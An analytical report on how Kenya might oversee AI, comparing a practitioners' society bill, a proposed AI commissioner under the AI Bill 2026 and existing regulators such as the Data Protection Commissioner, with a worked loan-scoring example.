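The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists the bold vision, the aim of a robust governance framework and the eight guiding principles among the strategy's "hits". It also describes the lack of responsive regulation as an obstacle to adopting AI. Walubengo had warned of the opposite problem, that excessive rules slow innovation. Both can be true, since a company may avoid a country because its rules are heavy or because nobody knows what the rules will be. The strategy's drafters also thought that uncertainty about regulation deterred investment.

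CIPIT describes Kenya's approach as soft law, which fits a strategy that leaves an AI act until later. But people from CIPIT also worked on the strategy. Its annex lists Melissa Omino as the legal expert and Florence Ogonjo as a member of the working group.

Michie wants any foreign partnership to build local skills and infrastructure, leave Kenya in control where necessary, and benefit the wider economy. Otherwise, he argues, the country will adopt AI without developing its own industry. The annex also lists a Michael Michie, from a different company, in the working group. If they are the same person, Michie helped write the strategy whose funding gaps he points out.

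No direct government reply to these assessments was found, but the roadmap acknowledges some of the problems, including fragmented data, a shortage of specialists and weak rules on privacy and data sharing. It puts Kenya 93rd globally for government readiness to use AI and says this falls short of the government's own targets.

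## Who should oversee AI: a professional society, a commissioner or existing regulators

The National AI Strategy includes plans for safety audits, ethical impact assessments and a way for citizens to complain about AI, but its project tables do not name the bodies that would run them. The Robotics Society of Kenya has proposed a professional society for the field, and Senator Karen Nyamu has proposed an AI commissioner. Either could do this work, or Parliament could leave it to existing regulators, above all the Data Protection Commissioner.

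### A society of practitioners

The Robotics Society of Kenya is a non-profit organisation that promotes robotics, AI and chess in schools. The online text of its draft law, *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (2023), is dated 4 September 2023 but cites a draft cybercrime bill from 2025, so someone has revised it since.

Under this revised text, any Kenyan could join the new society for free. Six office bearers would run it, each with a degree focused on AI and robotics and at least three years' management experience. One of the society's functions is to appoint its own officers, and the draft gives no one outside the society the power to appoint the office bearers. The society's money would come from Parliament, fees, and donations or loans that the finance minister approves.

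The society would both promote and regulate the industry. It would set standards, inspect firms and enforce a code of practice, which it would develop with public agencies such as the Data Protection Commissioner and the Communications Authority. The draft bans face recognition in public spaces, social scoring and AI that manipulates behaviour. Other high-risk systems would need risk assessments and human oversight, but the draft gives no clear test for which systems count as high-risk.

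The same draft would also create a national robotics and AI commission to write regulations, and let each of Kenya's 47 counties set its own criteria for registering AI businesses. It does not explain whose rules would prevail. Other clauses, such as those on chess clubs and a universal basic income, have little to do with oversight.

### The disputed fine and prison term

Press reports disagree about whether the 2023 Society Bill included fines and prison terms for unlicensed firms. TechCabal's *Kenya's AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* (2024) reported a fine of up to one million shillings, up to two years in prison, or both. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's AI bill, reportedly proposing a 2-year jail term for unlicensed businesses* found neither penalty in the bill.

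The revised text is consistent with Techpoint Africa's report. It has no licensing clause, and its only offence concerns conflicts of interest at the society's meetings, punishable by a fine of up to 500,000 shillings or up to seven years in prison.

But TechCabal quoted one clause from the earlier draft that let the society grant licences and another that set a fine "not exceeding one million shillings". When the draft reached Parliament, DataGuidance, a legal news service, described a compulsory paid licence, the fine and the prison term. A critical blog post, *The Kenya Robotics and AI Society Bill 2023*, also quotes a general penalty clause that is missing from the revised text.

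The earlier draft therefore almost certainly contained the fine. It very probably contained the two-year term as well, although none of these sources quotes the wording. The original filing would show whether it did, but no copy turned up. The petitioners seem to have dropped the licence and its penalties later, perhaps after August 2024, when Clyde & Co's *Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill* (2024) still described the penalties. Clyde & Co also criticised the draft for lacking detailed risk categories, and the revised text has some. Techpoint Africa may have read a different copy.

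### The petitioners' case and its critics

Fred Sagwe, a schoolteacher who co-founded the Robotics Society, made the case for a professional society in *Proposed Legislation for the Establishment of the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society* (2023). He argued that AI could create jobs and businesses but also threaten privacy and put people out of work, and that a professional body could support innovation while upholding ethical standards. The Speaker's summary of the petition, in the parliamentary record Mzalendo keeps online, gives Worldcoin as an example of the danger. Worldcoin offered people cryptocurrency for eye scans. The example is awkward because the complaints were about privacy and security, and Kenya already had a regulator for personal data.

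Members of the Public Petitions Committee were suspicious of an industry that asked to regulate itself. The MP Marwa Kitayama asked "what kind of harm has AI caused to this country" to make the society want this, according to The Mount Kenya Times' *House Committee Considers Petition On The Proposed Enactment Of A Robotics And AI Bill*. Sagwe answered that the society was borrowing from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. But public authorities enforce the GDPR, so it is a better precedent for oversight by the Data Protection Commissioner than by a society of practitioners.

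The American Chamber of Commerce wanted the bill withdrawn until its backers had consulted more widely. According to Mwanaspoti's *Why IT experts want State to reject the new robotics bill*, Alex Gakuru, who led the chamber's delegation to Parliament, said the bill would be "a national disaster". He also said it dealt mainly with robotics and was so poorly drafted that someone might challenge it in court. The chamber had an interest in the outcome because it speaks for American businesses, some of which might have needed licences.

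Its complaint about the drafting is easy to confirm, though. The licensing clause that TechCabal quoted let a county official set the terms on which the society granted a licence. After Kapiyo (2024) shared the news report on KICTANet's mailing list, Ali Hussein replied that the bill contained jargon from agriculture and the cotton industry. Even the revised text would have the society regulate the "by-products" of robotics and AI, probably because the drafters had adapted a farming law.

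*Why AI and Robotics Sector Needs Smart Regulations Urgently* (2024), an article on the website of Kenya's science commission, NACOSTI, argued that the bill copied frameworks from the Global North that might not suit a developing country, and that rushing into it could hinder innovation. The petition pointed to the EU's AI Act, but that law does not put a professional society in charge of the field. Business Daily published an argument for delaying AI laws, and Elizabeth Mutua, a university lecturer, told the newspaper that the proposal was a way for the government to create new offices and taxes without a proper AI law.

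TechCabal compared the draft to an earlier bill that would have required ICT practitioners to hold degrees and licences. Parliament passed that bill in June 2022, but President Uhuru Kenyatta declined to sign it. The comparison fits the early draft, which had a compulsory licence, but fits the revised text much less well because only office bearers would need a degree.

The 2023 Society Bill never got that far. In July 2024, when members of KICTANet's list were organising to stop it, Kivuva (2024) pointed out in *Kill the Kenya Robotics And Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* that Parliament had only a petition. The committee was due to report by 29 February 2024, but its report did not reach the National Assembly until 3 December 2025, according to the Parliament of Kenya's (2026) petitions tracker. The committee's recommendation is unknown. In late May 2026 the tracker listed the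 petition as concluded but showed no notice of a motion to adopt the report, although it showed such notices for several other petitions.

### An AI commissioner

Nyamu's bill came out eleven weeks after that report, in the other house of Parliament. According to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*, she said it would close gaps in older laws written without AI in mind and would not limit the use of AI. The bill's explanatory memorandum argues for a dedicated oversight institution, as EY (2026) noted. Neither argument shows that the institution has to be new. Parliament could fill gaps in the Data Protection Act by amending it.

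According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest*, an official summary without legal force, the Public Service Commission would advertise the commissioner's post, interview candidates and send three names to the president. The president would choose one, subject to Parliament's approval. The commissioner would need a master's degree and ten years' relevant experience, and could serve two five-year terms.

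Removing the commissioner would take fewer steps. The Public Service Commission would investigate a complaint and advise the minister, and the president could then dismiss the commissioner on the minister's recommendation. These steps do not include parliament's approval. Since the commissioner would also check how ministries use AI, a minister could have a motive to recommend dismissal. The grounds for dismissal include incompetence, which leaves room for judgement.

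The commissioner could inspect premises, demand information, summon witnesses, investigate complaints and impose fines. The commissioner would also chair an advisory committee that includes the ICT ministry, the Data Protection Commissioner's office, the science commission, county nominees, two experts in ethics and human rights, and one person from civil society. It would have no seat for the AI industry, the Communications Authority or the Central Bank.

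The bill sorts AI systems into four levels:

| Risk level | Which systems | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Those that pose severe threats | Using one is an offence, unless regulations allow it |
| High | Those in critical sectors such as health, education, farming, finance, security and employment | Risk and human rights assessments before use, records, security and human oversight |
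| Limited | Those with moderate risks | General duties, such as disclosing what the system does |
| Minimal | Those with negligible risks | The digest sets out no separate rules |

The definition of high risk is less clear than it appears in the table. A clause that Oraro & Company Advocates quote covers systems that pose "significant risks" to health, safety, rights or welfare, "as prescribed by regulations". A program that schedules fertiliser deliveries is used in a critical sector but hardly threatens anyone's rights. The minister would have to settle such cases in regulations, so a developer could not know from the bill alone which duties applied.

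Offences such as using a high-risk system without a risk assessment carry the highest penalty, a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison or both. Failing to disclose required information could bring a fine of up to one million shillings or six months in prison. The same penalty could apply to breaking the commissioner's ethical guidelines, if this led to bias, discrimination or harm. The digest does not include the turnover-based fine described in press reports.

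### Objections to the AI Bill 2026

The Senate committee that rejected the bill in October was worried about small developers. Nyongesa had similarly warned in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) that a student with a small digital project could face rules designed for billion-dollar companies. Most student projects would probably fall into the lower risk levels. But a student whose app diagnosed diseases in maize might have to assess its effects on human rights before releasing it, because farming is on the list of critical sectors.

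The government would also have to pay for the new office's commissioner, staff, equipment and pensions, and for the nationwide AI literacy programmes the commissioner would have to run. Since Kenya has no dedicated AI budget, Parliament could create the office but give it too little money to inspect anyone. Honest firms would then pay for their assessments while others ignored the law.

The AI commissioner's role would also overlap with the data commissioner's, because the bill would make compliance with the Data Protection Act one of the duties for high-risk systems. Both could investigate the same lender over the same data. The bill would let the AI commissioner avoid this by delegating powers to another regulator, but if existing regulators did most of the work, there would be less reason to create the office.

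The objection about political expression concerns deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people. iAfrica reported growing concern about them ahead of elections. The bill would make it an offence to distribute AI-generated content that uses someone's image, voice or likeness without consent, if it causes or is likely to cause harm, misinformation or defamation. This could protect a candidate from a fabricated confession, but it could also threaten a cartoonist who used AI to mock the president without the president's consent. The minister, who is a politician, could make exceptions for legitimate uses and would therefore decide how much political satire to allow.

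The timing Liz Orembo criticised in her article on political expression also matters here, because the policy consultations still under way could have led to a different choice of regulator.

At the end of August, Mzalendo listed the bill at the second reading stage, with no recorded vote. The committee rejected it in October, five months after the committee was originally due to report.

### Regulators that already exist

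Parliament could instead divide oversight by subject. The Data Protection Commissioner would oversee AI that uses personal data, the Communications Authority would cover telecoms and broadcasting, and the Central Bank would cover lending. Each already regulates its field, so Parliament would not need to create a new office. However, their staff would need training, and some systems would raise issues outside any one regulator's remit. Software that screens job applicants uses personal data, for example, but bias against older applicants is also a matter of employment law.

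Section 35 of the Data Protection Act already gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if another law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has consented. The organisation must still tell the person in writing that software alone made the decision. The person can then ask the organisation to reconsider or to make a new decision that does not rely on software alone.

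A lender could still try to avoid the section by having a clerk click "confirm" on every rejection and arguing that a human took part. The section also helps people only after a decision, although another part of the Act requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The AI Bill 2026 would add a second assessment of much the same risks. The bill's main benefit would be to cover harmful systems that use no personal data, such as software that controls machinery.

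The National AI Strategy is compatible with oversight by existing regulators but does not commit Kenya to it. The strategy leaves an AI act until later, and that act could create a commissioner.

### One loan application under each arrangement

Suppose a small Nairobi firm sells software that scores applicants for mobile loans. A lender uses it to reject everyone below a certain score, including a market trader whose income is irregular but who has always repaid her debts. The answers below are based on the texts and summaries of each proposal and on current law.

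| Arrangement | Who must approve the software | Who hears the trader's complaint | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional society, early draft | The society licenses the firm | Unclear | A court, if the firm has no licence |
| Professional society, revised draft | Nobody | Unclear, though the society could inspect the firm | The society, under its code of conduct, if the firm is a member |
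| AI commissioner | Apparently nobody, but the firm and the lender must assess the risks first | The AI commissioner | The commissioner or a court |
| Existing regulators | Nobody, but the lender needs a Central Bank licence | The lender, then the Data Protection Commissioner | The Data Protection Commissioner, the Central Bank or a court |
| Walubengo's endorsed code | An authority endorses the code, not the software | He does not say | He does not say |

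The early draft would have controlled the firm mainly at the licensing stage and given the trader little help afterwards. The firm would have paid for a licence from a society whose officers might include its competitors. Once licensed, it would not have faced any of the known penalties for producing an unfair score.

Under the AI Bill 2026, the software would be high-risk because it is used in finance. The firm and the lender would have to assess its risks, document how it reaches a score and allow a human to intervene. The commissioner would review the assessments for public-sector systems, but the digest describes no such review for private ones. If the firm skipped the assessment, it could face the five-million-shilling fine, and a director who knew and did nothing could go to prison. These penalties are a heavy risk for a firm with a handful of employees, but the duties would make it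 more likely to notice that its software gives lower scores to people with irregular incomes.

Under current law, the trader could ask the lender to have a person review her application. If it refused, she could complain to the Data Protection Commissioner, who can order the lender to comply and fine it up to five million shillings or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a small company, this maximum is much lower than the one in the AI Bill 2026. The Data Protection Act also entitles her to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the Act. She would receive nothing from the Bill's fines, so they would not resolve Walubengo's question about who is liable for harm.

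But she might not win under current law either. A score can be inaccurate without breaking the Act, and the person who reconsiders her application may trust the software. She also has to know that software rejected her application. The lender must tell her, but if it didn't, she would struggle to prove that.

An endorsed code could require firms to test their scores on people with irregular incomes, which neither bill explicitly does. It would protect the trader only if the firm had signed up to it or a law made it binding.

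### How the designs compare with Walubengo's argument

Searches found no statement by Walubengo on the choice of regulator or on the two bills. He did not post in the KICTANet thread that Kapiyo started. The designs can still be compared with the arrangement in his 2023 article, in which companies and civil society write a code and a public authority endorses and oversees it.

The 2023 Society Bill proposes a stronger form of self-regulation than Walubengo's. Practitioners would write and enforce the rules. Public agencies would help develop the code of practice, but the draft does not require any of them to endorse it, and civil society has no guaranteed place among the officers. Walubengo's warning about excessive regulation could also apply to the early draft's compulsory licence, though he may not have seen it that way.

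The AI Bill 2026 provides for the public authority, but the commissioner would write the codes of practice. Companies could comment through consultations, though they would have no seat on the advisory committee. Parliament could bring the bill closer to Walubengo's process by letting industry and civil society draft a code for each sector and send it to the commissioner for approval.

The Data Protection Commissioner could try something similar without waiting for a new AI law. The Data Protection Act makes it the office's job to promote self-regulation among organisations that handle personal data, and lets it issue codes of practice and develop guidelines for particular sectors with the people affected. Lenders, software firms and consumer groups could draft a code for loan scoring and ask the Commissioner to adopt it. The code would cover only personal data, and the Commissioner could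 refuse to adopt it.
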